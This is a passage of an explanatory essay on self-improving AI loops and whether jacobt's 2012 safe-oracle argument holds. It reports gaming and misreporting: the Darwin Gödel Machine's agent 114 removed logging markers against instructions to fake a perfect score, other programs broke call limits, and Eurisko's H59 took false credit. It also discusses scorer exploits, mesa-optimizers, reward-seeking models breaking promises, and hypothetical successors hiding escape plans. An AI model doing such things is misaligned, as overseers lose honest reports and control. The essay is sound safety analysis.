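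On Polyglot's 50 search exercises, hyperagents improved from 14% to 34%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they weren't designed for coding. Zhang and colleagues also ran them on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the median test scores over five runs were 0.710 for the papers and 0.372 for the robot. With a meta agent that couldn't change, they were 0.0 and 0.213. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly lower than the hyperagents.

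The meta agents added tools for their own work. One wrote a log that compared the average score of the last five versions with that of the previous five. Another kept notes on which versions had done best, why a change had gone too far and what to try next.

### Two editors, one starting point

A better final score doesn't show that the later editors were better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) give an example in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Two programs both score zero, but one is easier to improve. Any editor would raise its score by 0.8 points and the other's by 0.1. If an early editor works on the harder program and a later one on the easier program, the later editor appears eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled.

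Repeating the run can't show whether a later editor is better if each program always comes with the same editor. A swap test can show this by giving an earlier and a later editor the same starting program and the same budget, then comparing the results. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better editor, only four had run this test.

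In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this design. They took meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and compared them with the original meta agent on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent started with the same task agent and ran for 50 rounds without being changed further. The original gained nothing in the median run, while the transferred meta agents gained 0.620. Transferring the old task agents without their meta agents gained only 0.100, so the advantage clearly lay in the meta agents.

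But the starting task agent scored 0.0 only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Part of the 0.620 comes from fixing the format, which let the language model's existing knowledge of mathematics count toward the score. When a transferred meta agent started from a good human-written grader instead, 200 rounds of further self-modification improved the test score from 0.670 to 0.700. The hyperagents had probably learned to get a broken program working in an unfamiliar setting, which is a real editing skill, but the gain from 0.0 to 0.620 is weak evidence of how well they improve programs that already work.

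In AIDE², the human-built agent had proposed every edit. Srikanth and colleagues tested replacing it with the version in use after 50 steps. They made two sets of three 50-step runs, all starting from that version. In one set, that version proposed the edits itself, and in the other the human-built agent did. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-editing runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but the runs varied too much to show that either editor was better.

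The discovered agent therefore did about as well as the human-built editor. Srikanth and colleagues still conclude that a new agent should take over the editing only if it edits better than the agent that produced it. In the 2012 design, by contrast, the program with the higher score automatically takes over the search. A loop can avoid this by keeping two current best programs, one for the tasks and one for the editing, and testing each separately. The editing test takes much longer, though. Six runs of 50 steps, done one after another at the pace of the original AIDE² run, would take about 24 days.

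### Compounding or tapering

Gains compound only if each improvement makes the next one easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states this as a test of whether a successor achieves a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed. Work is a better measure than points because a program near the maximum score has few points left to gain.

Suppose an agent scores 20% and can reach at most 60% with its underlying model. Its first edit closes 10% of that gap, and each later edit closes a share of the remaining gap that is one tenth larger than the previous share. The agent gets better at editing each time, yet the first four gains are 4.0, 3.96, 3.88 and 3.75 points. Neither shrinking gains nor a rising score is enough to tell whether an agent is getting better at editing itself.

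The longer hyperagents experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether improvements compound. Zhang and colleagues let transferred and new hyperagents modify themselves for 200 rounds on the mathematics grading task. The transferred ones ended at 0.640 and the new ones at 0.610, which isn't a significant difference. The head start, which had been large after 50 rounds with fixed editors, was almost gone. Zhang and colleagues think scores were already hard to raise at that level, and they say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

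Other runs also slowed down. AIDE² accepted two of its first six proposals, then five of the next 79, and none of the last 14. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the average gain per edit fell. The run on factual knowledge by Qu and colleagues is an exception. Its score rose from 82.0% to 85.0% and then to 88.0%, and an updated system made the second step. But the two gains were equal, so they don't show acceleration, and the same system lost 12 points on a test of science questions during the run.

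The computation used for self-modification may also achieve more if used directly on the tasks. *Dalek* (2026) cites tests in which, at equal budgets, automatic scaffold editing didn't consistently beat giving the original agent more computation for each task.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues argue that current self-improvement consistently levels off because language models have only partial access to their own workings. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models that revised their answers without any outside check, so it is weak evidence about newer loops that test every change. A simpler explanation for leveling off in those loops is that they fix the easy flaws in a scaffold first and do not change the underlying model.

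So far, gains from editing a scaffold around a fixed model have tapered. Loops can produce better editors, as STOP and the hyperagents did, but each of these was a single improvement on a very simple starting program. Showing that gains compound would take a series of swap tests in which each new editor beats the last by a growing margin, and none of these experiments has done that. They also provide little evidence about loops that can train a much stronger model, which would raise the highest achievable score as well as the current one.

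## Programs that raise their score without getting better

A program's score can rise without the program getting better, even if the tests are exact and luck plays no part. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* gives the example of a scorer with a hidden fault that makes it return too high a score whenever a program accesses memory in a certain pattern. If a candidate happened to use that pattern, the gate would accept it, and later versions would keep the pattern because it raised their scores.

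jacobt didn't think that a program full of strange memory accesses would be especially dangerous. A program with a general method for exploiting the fault worried jacobt more, and the design's length penalty might favour it, because one general rule can take less code than a list of particular tricks.

Suppose each trick takes eight units of code and gives full marks on one of 100 training problems. At the post's sample penalty of 0.1 per unit, a program with all 100 tricks earns 100 points, loses 80 for its length and scores 0.20. A general exploit that takes 300 units and works on every problem scores 0.70. An honest program of the same length that solves 90 of the problems scores 0.60, so the exploit would replace it. An honest program could then replace the exploit only by scoring more than 0.70.

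jacobt's remedy is to disconnect the computer from the internet, physically if necessary, until the program has returned its answer. At worst, people would then get a bad answer. This protects the outside world, but in a self-improvement loop the bad answer becomes the next incumbent. Disconnecting the network also doesn't stop a program from overwriting its score on the same machine. That requires a barrier between the program and the scorer.

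### Four routes to a false gain

A program can raise its score without getting better by memorising the test problems, exploiting a fault in the scorer, altering the scorer or the records it uses, or neglecting qualities that the scorer doesn't measure. Lucky test results and the drift caused by time limits can also mislead a gate, even when the program does none of these things. The table shows how much four common defences help.

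| Route | Step limit | Length penalty | Held-out tests | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising the test problems | No | Yes, if set correctly | Yes | Only if it keeps the answers out of reach |
| Exploiting a fault in the scorer | No | No, exploits can be short | Only with a different scorer | No, but it can limit the harm |
| Altering the scorer or its records | No | No | Only if the program can't alter those too | Yes, if it covers both scorer and records |
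| Neglecting what isn't scored | No, may make it worse | No, may make it worse | Only if they test the neglected quality | No, but it can limit the harm during the search |

### Memorised answers

Looking up a stored answer takes very few steps, so a step limit doesn't prevent memorising, and a penalty for each step encourages it. Limiting the amount of code is more promising. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. In early runs without a limit, the scaffold accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks. Xu then limited how many lines each round could add, from 500 in the first round down to 100 in the fifth.

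The limit probably wasn't the only thing that discouraged memorising. The agents based on GPT models stayed below it, while the two based on GLM models came within four lines of it in the first round. Each round also used 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, so an answer memorised in one round was useless in the next.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 wrote scaffolds that scored about five points higher than the 49-line starting scaffold on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's scaffold scored lower than the starting one. Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold on five benchmarks not used in the search. It gained 12.5 points on average, but most of that came from one benchmark.

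Testing an agent on a different benchmark can also show whether its gain is more than memorised answers. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% from the run that used Polyglot itself. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### Faults in the scorer

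The 2012 post's subset-sum scorer lets an answer repeat a position, which a program can exploit with a general rule. It takes any positive number *a* and any negative number −*b* from the list, then uses *a* exactly *b* times and −*b* exactly *a* times. The total is *ab* − *ab* = 0. If 4 is at position 0 and −3 is at position 2, the answer is "0,0,0,2,2,2,2", which means three 4s and four −3s.

This method takes a few lines of code and, if the numbers are small, very few steps. It works just as fast on a list of 20 numbers, which has too many subsets to check within a million steps. It also gets full marks on lists that have no correct answer, so a program that really solves the problem can't match its score. Testing it on new subset-sum problems wouldn't expose it if the same scorer graded them. An independently written scorer probably would, because that scorer is unlikely to have the same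 fault.

Zelikman and colleagues found a scoring fault in the Self-Taught Optimizer. The scorer counted how many predictions matched the correct answers and divided by the number of test cases. When a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, the scorer reported an accuracy of over 1,000%.

A program can score above 100% because the scorer uses NumPy, a Python library that compares every prediction with every answer if one set is a column and the other is a row. With 30 test cases, that makes 900 comparisons. If half of them match by chance, the scorer divides 450 matches by 30 cases and reports 1,500%.

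An accuracy above 100% is easy to recognise as an error. The 2012 code checks that each answer's score is between 0 and 1, so it would have caught this error, but it wouldn't catch a false score of 0.95.

Programs can also raise their scores by breaking limits that aren't strictly enforced. In experiments by Zelikman and colleagues, most programs at first obeyed the limits on model calls and tests. But the programs that ignored the limits did better, so the loop selected those. At least one program tried to create a new model object with higher limits. An interpreter that counts the steps itself, as in the 2012 design, prevents this if it has no bugs.

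Zelikman and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of the programs their models wrote contained code that would run outside the protected test environment. A loop that tries thousands of candidates would still try some of these programs, and would keep any that raised the score.

### Eurisko

Self-modifying programs exploited their scoring long before language models existed. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program with hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making discoveries in fields such as mathematics and chip design. Each rule had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. Rules could create, change and delete other rules because Eurisko stored rules in the same form as everything else it worked on.

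For example, one rule was to try generalising anything that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a rule called H12 and replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed a first check for relevance more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules to prevent similar mistakes, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

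Eurisko was good at finding gaps in rules. In 1981, it designed a fleet that won a national tournament in a space-battle game nobody on the project had played. The tournament rules then changed in ways that cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko designed a different fleet for 1982 and won again. The same kind of search could find gaps in Eurisko's own scoring.

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see why at first. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose without it having to discover anything.

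This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat finally put a small part of the program in a protected "meta-level" that the rules couldn't change.

Another new rule was to delete all machine-written rules. It was machine-written itself and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. Lenat called this lucky, since Eurisko might have deleted many useful rules first.

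### A false perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent got a false perfect score even though Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring code fixed and hidden. The experiment aimed to stop a language model from making up tool use. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as plain text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

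To detect invented tool use, the starting agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was only imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for not inventing tool use and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

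In the 150-round run, agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. The agents in its lineage had first improved the logs and then tried fixes for the problem, such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its line. The second removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. With no markers to find, the check detected no invented tool use, even though the model was still making it up. A greedy loop choosing between these two agents would have picked agent 114.

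Nothing in the score indicated a problem, but Zhang and colleagues were also monitoring the code changes, and the archive had preserved the edit. A comment in the new code described the edit as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine cleanup.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that such hacking was more common when the agents could read those functions. But the agents could still change the code that produced the evidence the functions checked. Held-out tasks wouldn't have exposed agent 114 either, because the same check wouldn't have worked on those tasks.

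### Qualities that nobody scores

A program can also lose a feature its designers value while solving the test problems as intended. For example, it might ask for confirmation before deleting a file, though none of the problems involves deleting files. If that safeguard takes five units of code, removing it raises the score by 0.005 at the 2012 post's sample settings with 100 problems, and the greedy rule accepts the change. Penalties for steps and length make such losses more likely because they lower the score for code that doesn't help solve the test problems.

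Eurisko made risky speedups of this kind to its own code. It was written in Lisp, which has two functions for comparing data. EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ tests only whether they are the same object in memory. EQ is faster but sometimes gives a different answer. Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its code, which occasionally helped but usually caused errors. If a test set contained only cases where the two functions agree, every such replacement would raise the program's score.

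Scorers also don't usually measure how readable the code is. Srikanth and colleagues found that the agents AIDE² produced were complex and hard to interpret. The researchers couldn't tell which parts improved performance and which, if any, were useless leftovers. One rule added to the final agent was meant to keep it from choosing solutions that scored high by luck. When they replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed the agent's choice.

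### When an agent would change its own goal

The programs described so far didn't have to plan their false gains, because selection by score was enough to preserve those gains. An agent that plans ahead might also change its own measure of success. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can replace its utility function at any time would do so.

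In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent does this depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it predicts how the change would affect its play.

Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady reward of *r*, starting with the next move, is then worth *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* + … = 10*r*. The agent would earn an average of 0.5 per move with its original goal, but only 0.1 with the new goal because it would have no reason to play well. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value each choice.

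| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Expected behaviour after the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Plays as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Plays badly | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because the new function will rate every situation as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it uses that goal to judge the worse chess it would play after the change.

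Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out behaving optimally, every modified version of itself that it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also gives no protection if the original goal is wrong, and a realistic agent would resist correction because a corrected version would do worse by the agent's current goal.

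The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent altering the input to its utility function. The chess agent could leave the function alone and change the chess program so that it reports high rewards even when the agent loses. H59 and agent 114 similarly altered the records but not the scoring rule.

Unlike the realistic agent, a greedy loop doesn't consider the later effects of a change before accepting it, even if its present scorer judges every change. Suppose a candidate includes a replacement scorer that always returns 1. If the present scorer gives the candidate 0.501 and the incumbent 0.500, the gate accepts the candidate together with its scorer. Every program then scores 1, and because the gate requires a strictly higher score, the loop never accepts another change. The loop's designers therefore have to prevent candidates from changing the scorer.

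### A scorer the program can't edit

The 2012 design protects its scoring by keeping the scorer, training problems and thread fixed. The program returns only an answer, and the interpreter counts the steps, so if the interpreter works correctly, the program can't alter any of the records used to score it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, the scoring code was protected, but the agents' own code wrote the log. A safer design would have the tools record their own use in a file that the agents can't change.

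A scorer can be wrong even if the loop can't edit it, and the subset-sum exploit works on such a scorer too. Because the loop can't change a protected scorer, people have to find and fix its faults.

One of AIDE²'s hidden scoring scripts crashed on all of its test cases if any single case failed. The final agent included a small patch that kept one failure from ruining the whole evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault rather than exploiting it.

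But this repair may also have raised the agent's score, since a partly correct solution no longer lost all its points. Part of AIDE²'s measured gain may therefore come from the repair and not from better research. Selection by score favours any change that raises the score, whether it makes the scorer more accurate or less. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how its own hidden evaluation ran, and someone could have used the same access to add a harmful change.

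### Hidden evaluation

AIDE² gives an agent only a public score while it works on a task, but accepts or rejects rewrites based on a private score, calculated from data withheld from the agent. A solution that memorises the public data therefore gains nothing on the private score. The fixed budget per task also prevents a rewrite from scoring higher by using more resources.

Some information still gets through, because the separate agent that proposes the rewrites receives the private scores of all earlier versions and can examine the files from their evaluations. Over 99 proposals, it could learn a good deal about what scores well on the hidden tests. Hiding the data also doesn't help if the public and private scorers share a fault.

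Tests outside the loop suggest that most of the improvement was real. The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the search. However, an earlier version, accepted at step 47, beat the final agent on two of the four despite its lower private score, so the later gains in private score didn't carry over to every benchmark.

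Srikanth and colleagues also tested directly for reward hacking. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and received each kernel's speed when run alone. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the starting agent hacked its reward in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built one.

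Reward hacking fell even though the loop hadn't selected for that, so selecting by score doesn't always increase it. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score, which may have helped, but the test can't show which change was responsible. The two rates correspond to only 21 and 12 of 38 combinations, and the agents came from a single run, so part of the difference could be luck.

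### Human review

A person who reads the code can catch false gains that the score doesn't show. Agent 114's edit was a few lines long, and anyone who knew what the markers were for could see the problem. Reviewers can also notice when a program has lost a safeguard that no test covers.

A greedy loop rejects most candidates, which makes it fairly practical for a person to review the ones it accepts. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, so a reviewer who read only those would have had less than one a day. Lenat had a harder job with H59, which had reached nearly the highest possible Worth before anyone understood what it did.

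Software can do some of the reviewing. Xu ran a script over all the records from the final evaluations to flag suspicious behaviour, and other agents then checked the flagged records. Confirmed cheating would have reduced an attempt's score to 0, but the reviewing agents confirmed none. A script can only find the kinds of cheating its author thought of, and the reviewing agents can make mistakes too. Xu also added the reference answers and grading tests only after each agent being evaluated had finished.

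Review gets harder as programs grow. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold grew from 49 lines to 430 in Xu's first five rounds, which is still short enough to read in one sitting. A much larger scaffold might not be, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the surrounding code can misjudge even a small edit. A length penalty would help keep programs readable but could also favour short exploits. If a loop edits the model's weights instead, the reviewer has to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, which can have the same faults as the scorer.

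## Whether short-sighted selection keeps such programs safe

jacobt thought the loop's short-sightedness would make its programs safe, because they would have no reason to answer questions in ways that served plans of their own. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* gives an example of such an answer. A program writes a software design that meets its specification but contains a deliberate bug, which later breaks into computers on the internet and puts them to work for the program. jacobt's argument that this won't happen has three steps:

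1. The gate accepts a rewrite only if it raises the score immediately.
2. Selection therefore never favours a rewrite for its later effects.
3. The resulting programs therefore don't pursue long-term plans.

jacobt used "long-term plan" to mean giving up some problem-solving ability now to gain resources later. The gate rules this out. A candidate that scores 0.49 because it spends steps preparing an escape can't replace an incumbent that scores 0.50, whatever it might gain later. But some plans don't lower a program's test score. The design with the deliberate bug meets its specification, so it scores the same as one without the bug. jacobt needed an argument about the programs' motives to rule out such plans.

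### A solver in a closed room

jacobt asks the reader to imagine being trapped in a room with a series of problems. Each solution earns a reward that depends on its quality, say ten lives saved and a year of happiness, and has no other effect on anything the solver values. One of the problems is to write a successor, a program that solves all the other problems better than the solver does. The solver has good reason to write the best successor it can. It has no reason to change its other answers to help that successor, because a fixed procedure grades each answer separately.

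A commenter asked whether the solver also cares about future rewards. If so, it might give up one unit of reward today for a 10% chance of 100 units later by writing a successor with a hidden function that would set the solver free. jacobt replied that the solver terminates after collecting its reward and before the successor starts, so it cannot benefit from later rewards.

The solver also doesn't regard the successor as a continuation of itself. According to jacobt, this is because the solver's predecessor cared only about its problems and therefore designed the solver to do the same. jacobt admitted that this seems circular, but pointed out that the chain starts with human programmers who want only a good problem solver. The argument is therefore an induction in which the first program has short-sighted motives and every program with such motives writes a successor that shares them.

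The second half of this induction doesn't follow from the thought experiment. The solver's reward depends on the successor's score, not on its motives. As jacobt writes, "You really don't care what your successor is going to do". Suppose the solver can write one successor that scores 0.900 and only solves problems, or another that scores 0.901 and will try to escape once people start using it. The second earns the solver a higher reward, so a perfectly short-sighted solver would choose it, and the gate would accept it.

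Short-sighted motives therefore pass from one program to the next only if the programs that have them also score highest. jacobt had some reason to expect this, because solving the given problem is a simple goal and any further aim takes extra code. At the post's sample settings with 100 training problems, 20 units of code for a hidden aim would lower the score by 0.02.

### A first program with its own aims

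The first half of the induction is also open to doubt. One commenter imagined a first program that was a crude simulation of a human brain, knew how the loop worked, and was trying to take over the world. The argument would clearly fail in that case, so its conclusion must depend on what the first program is like. The commenter thought that a program powerful enough to start the process would have to meet many extra conditions.

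This objection applies to the second step of the argument. The gate never selects a rewrite for its later effects, but the incumbent chooses which candidate to submit. Suppose an incumbent with a score of 0.500 has a long-term aim and finds two possible successors. One scores 0.510 and lacks the aim, while the other scores 0.505 and shares it. The incumbent submits the second, and the gate accepts it without testing the first. The aim can survive this way as long as the incumbent keeps finding improvements that preserve it.

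The incumbent could easily detect the rounds in which it writes its successor, because the problem it receives in those rounds contains the program scorer's source code. It would also have a reason to preserve its aim. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, for example, evaluates every modification by its current goal.

Because the 2012 design lets people submit candidates too, someone could find the version that scores 0.510 and replace the incumbent with it. Independent proposals would therefore tend to remove an aim only if it lowers the score.

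jacobt replied that nobody should start with a program that has drives related to the outside world, and that a program for solving mathematical problems doesn't need them. Most machine learning techniques, jacobt added, have no such drives. The commenter answered that most of those techniques also couldn't drive this kind of self-improvement, and that a first program capable of it wouldn't look like them.

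Today's loops do start from machine learning, but of a kind neither of them described. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it starts with a great deal of information about people, computers and tests. In most of these loops, the model stays fixed while the scaffold changes. A separate training process produced the model and any aims it may have, and the gate never selects among models. So even if jacobt's argument were valid, it would apply only to the scaffold.

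### Rewrites that don't pass through the gate

The same commenter also doubted that the official procedure would remain the main route to improvement, because if the loop could produce rapid self-improvement, it would probably soon produce a program that improved itself directly. The objection is to the first step, since some rewrites would then bypass the greedy gate.

After ten failed rounds, the incumbent has enough steps to write and test new versions of itself in about 1,000 internal rounds of a million steps each. It could judge these versions by any rule, including a rule that sacrificed an immediate gain for a later one. The gate would test only the candidate the incumbent finally returned.

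In jacobt's code, each run starts with only the problem and leaves behind only an answer, so internal improvements disappear unless the incumbent writes them into that answer. Another commenter suggested restoring the system to its earlier state after each problem so that it couldn't accumulate knowledge, and asking it only abstract mathematical questions that provably reveal too little about the outside world. A coding agent that keeps notes between tasks has neither protection.

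Some later systems deliberately give up the second step. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by their descendants' results, so it favours programs for their effects on later rounds. Those effects are test scores rather than influence over people, but jacobt's argument from greedy selection does not cover such a system.

### Evolution and "whatever works"

Even if every rewrite has to pass a greedy test, the third step may still fail, because a process without foresight can produce programs that plan ahead. Evolution has done something similar. A commenter pointed out that natural selection rewards organisms only for solving their immediate problems. Small improvements still led to brains that could do calculus.

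jacobt welcomed this example as evidence that the loop could create intelligence. But evolution is also evidence against jacobt's safety argument, because the intelligence it produced makes long-term plans. Another commenter wrote that hill climbing, the repeated choice of small improvements, gives you "whatever works" and not necessarily anything sane. The example was people who want to maximise the number of souls in heaven, though nothing in their evolution gave them any sign that heaven exists.

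jacobt called this a good point. A program might have some other goal that happened to make it good at solving problems. jacobt didn't know how likely this was, but thought it less likely because the goal of just solving the problems is simple and also works well.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed this concern into a general theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a program a mesa-optimizer if a training process produced it and it searches for good options itself, according to its own objective. That objective may differ from the training objective, and the safety properties of the training process may not carry over to the program.

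In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and either earns full marks. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that looks for red things will skilfully go to the wrong place. Human evolution shows a similar mismatch, because it selects for passing on genes, but people can decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present evolution only as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen.

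Their theory is about trained models such as neural networks, not programs that rewrite their own code. The 2012 design differs in a way that favours jacobt's argument. A maze-running network has to store some objective in its weights, while jacobt's program receives the scorer for each problem as input. It can search directly for answers that the scorer rates highly, so it doesn't need an objective of its own.

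### The shortest route to a high score

A commenter thought that a program with general planning abilities was likely to score highest. Such a program would benefit from a good model of mathematics, its computing resources and the other programs it runs. Writing one general system that models the world and pursues goals may be easier than writing many specialised behaviours, especially when the scorer penalises length.

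Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. A training process has *P* bits to spend on a program that will face *N* different situations, each needing its own behaviour. It can tune the program for each situation in advance, or it can build a program that does *x* bits of searching whenever it runs. Building such a program costs *f*(*x*) bits. The best choice is

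$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x\right)$$

The process has to divide its tuning among all *N* situations, but the program can apply its full search to whichever one it faces. For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With ten situations, the best program does five bits of searching, and tuning adds 997.5 bits for each. With 100 situations, it does 50 bits of searching, and tuning adds 75. With 200 or more, all 10,000 bits go into building a program that searches.

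The 2012 design's deliberately wide range of training problems and its penalty on program length both favour programs that search while they run. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of a length penalty with a long maze, where a general method for finding a path can be shorter than a list of every turn. They expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, because searching adds to running time.

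jacobt's scorer has both penalties, and their balance depends on the number of training problems. With 100 problems at the sample settings, one unit of code costs as much as 1,000 extra steps on every problem. A search that replaces 200 units of specialised code therefore pays for itself if it adds fewer than 200,000 steps per problem. With 10,000 problems, one unit of code costs only as much as ten steps per problem, so the same search could add only 2,000.

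jacobt always intended the programs to search for good answers, so searching isn't a problem by itself. The danger is that the same planning code can serve almost any goal. Without a general planner, a long-term aim might take a great deal of code. With one, it might take only a few units, and the length penalty would be much less of an obstacle.

The commenter also asked whether a starting program would be safe if it used local search to find better problem-solving strategies, with its current strategy predicting where to look. jacobt said it would, because each search still looked for an immediate solution, and a program that hacked into other computers would score no higher. The commenter answered that partly self-directed hill climbing can do odd and unpredictable things, as human evolution did, and jacobt didn't reply.

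The commenter who had brought up the ancient ape made a better argument for safety. In this analogy, a medieval peasant must chop more wood each day than the neighbours or die, and has a computer but no manual. In theory, the peasant could use the computer to break into a bank account and buy freedom. But no simple use of it helps with chopping wood, so the peasant never learns to use it. Similarly, a program that gains nothing from simple actions in the outside world cannot gradually learn complicated ones.

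Even if a planner is the best program, the loop might never produce it, because it could get stuck at a local optimum first. Hubinger and colleagues call the underlying idea reachability.

Short-sighted selection is a much better safeguard for a loop that makes small changes to a simple program than for one that uses a language model. A language model can make several connected changes in one edit, and it has already learned how computers work from its training data.

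### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments show that training by reward can make a model do whatever earns the reward, against its developers' wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which used a grader's scores to shape the model's weights and included no safety training.

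A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

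A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued.

The documents may have affected more than the model's picture of its grader. After reading them, both copies of the earlier version broke the promise much less often than that version had before, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. But that wouldn't explain why the gap grew. The average over 14 other coding tests also shifted towards the grader, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The results changed little when the documents contrasted two authorities that weren't graders.

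Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, because following the grader is a general strategy that earns high scores in many environments. Hubinger and colleagues' model gives a similar reason to expect varied tasks to favour general methods over specialised ones.

These results come from trained models, not from loops that rewrite code, but they fit jacobt's picture surprisingly well. A model that cares only about its present grade closely resembles the solver in the closed room. In the experiment, such a model breaks a promise when it expects a reward for doing so, so even that solver may not be safe.

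The experiment doesn't show that the model had a long-term plan. A model might pursue a high grade for its own sake, or to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their test can't distinguish the two motives. A greedy gate can't either, because programs with either motive earn the same score while someone is grading them.

Asking a model about its motives is also unreliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that choice. A self-improvement loop that screened out programs for bad answers to such questions might keep those best at recognising the questions as tests.

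The third step of jacobt's argument is therefore the weakest. A correctly built greedy gate judges each official rewrite only by its immediate score, so it creates no pressure for plans that lower that score. But the goals of the resulting programs still depend on the first program, on which kinds of program score highest and, in present-day loops, on the language model's training.

### When people act on the answers

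A program that makes no plans could still be dangerous because of what people do with its answers. In the 2012 design, fixed code grades each answer before the answer leaves the isolated computer, so a program can't raise its grade by influencing people. This protection doesn't depend on the program's goals, but it works only if later events don't change the grade.

Forecasting can break that condition. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that if people judge a system by the accuracy of its predictions, it has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, which may then cause the bank to fail. A loop that scored programs on such forecasts would favour programs whose forecasts were self-fulfilling, even if none of the programs planned this.

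*Oracle AI* also warns that predictors may influence people through their predictions. Its reading list includes Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), which links to jacobt's post. jacobt suggested using the program to predict the future by finding a simple model that fits past data. Fixed code can grade such a model without waiting for future events, which avoids the incentive to influence people.

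People could also turn the problem solver into an agent. One commenter described how to do this with two ordinary questions. People would first ask the solver for a good model of the real world based on past observations, then for a plan that would achieve some goal according to that model. If they carried out the plan, or let software do so, the combined system would pursue a long-term goal even though the solver never had one. The objection is that the three steps of jacobt's argument, even if correct, don't make the technology safe.

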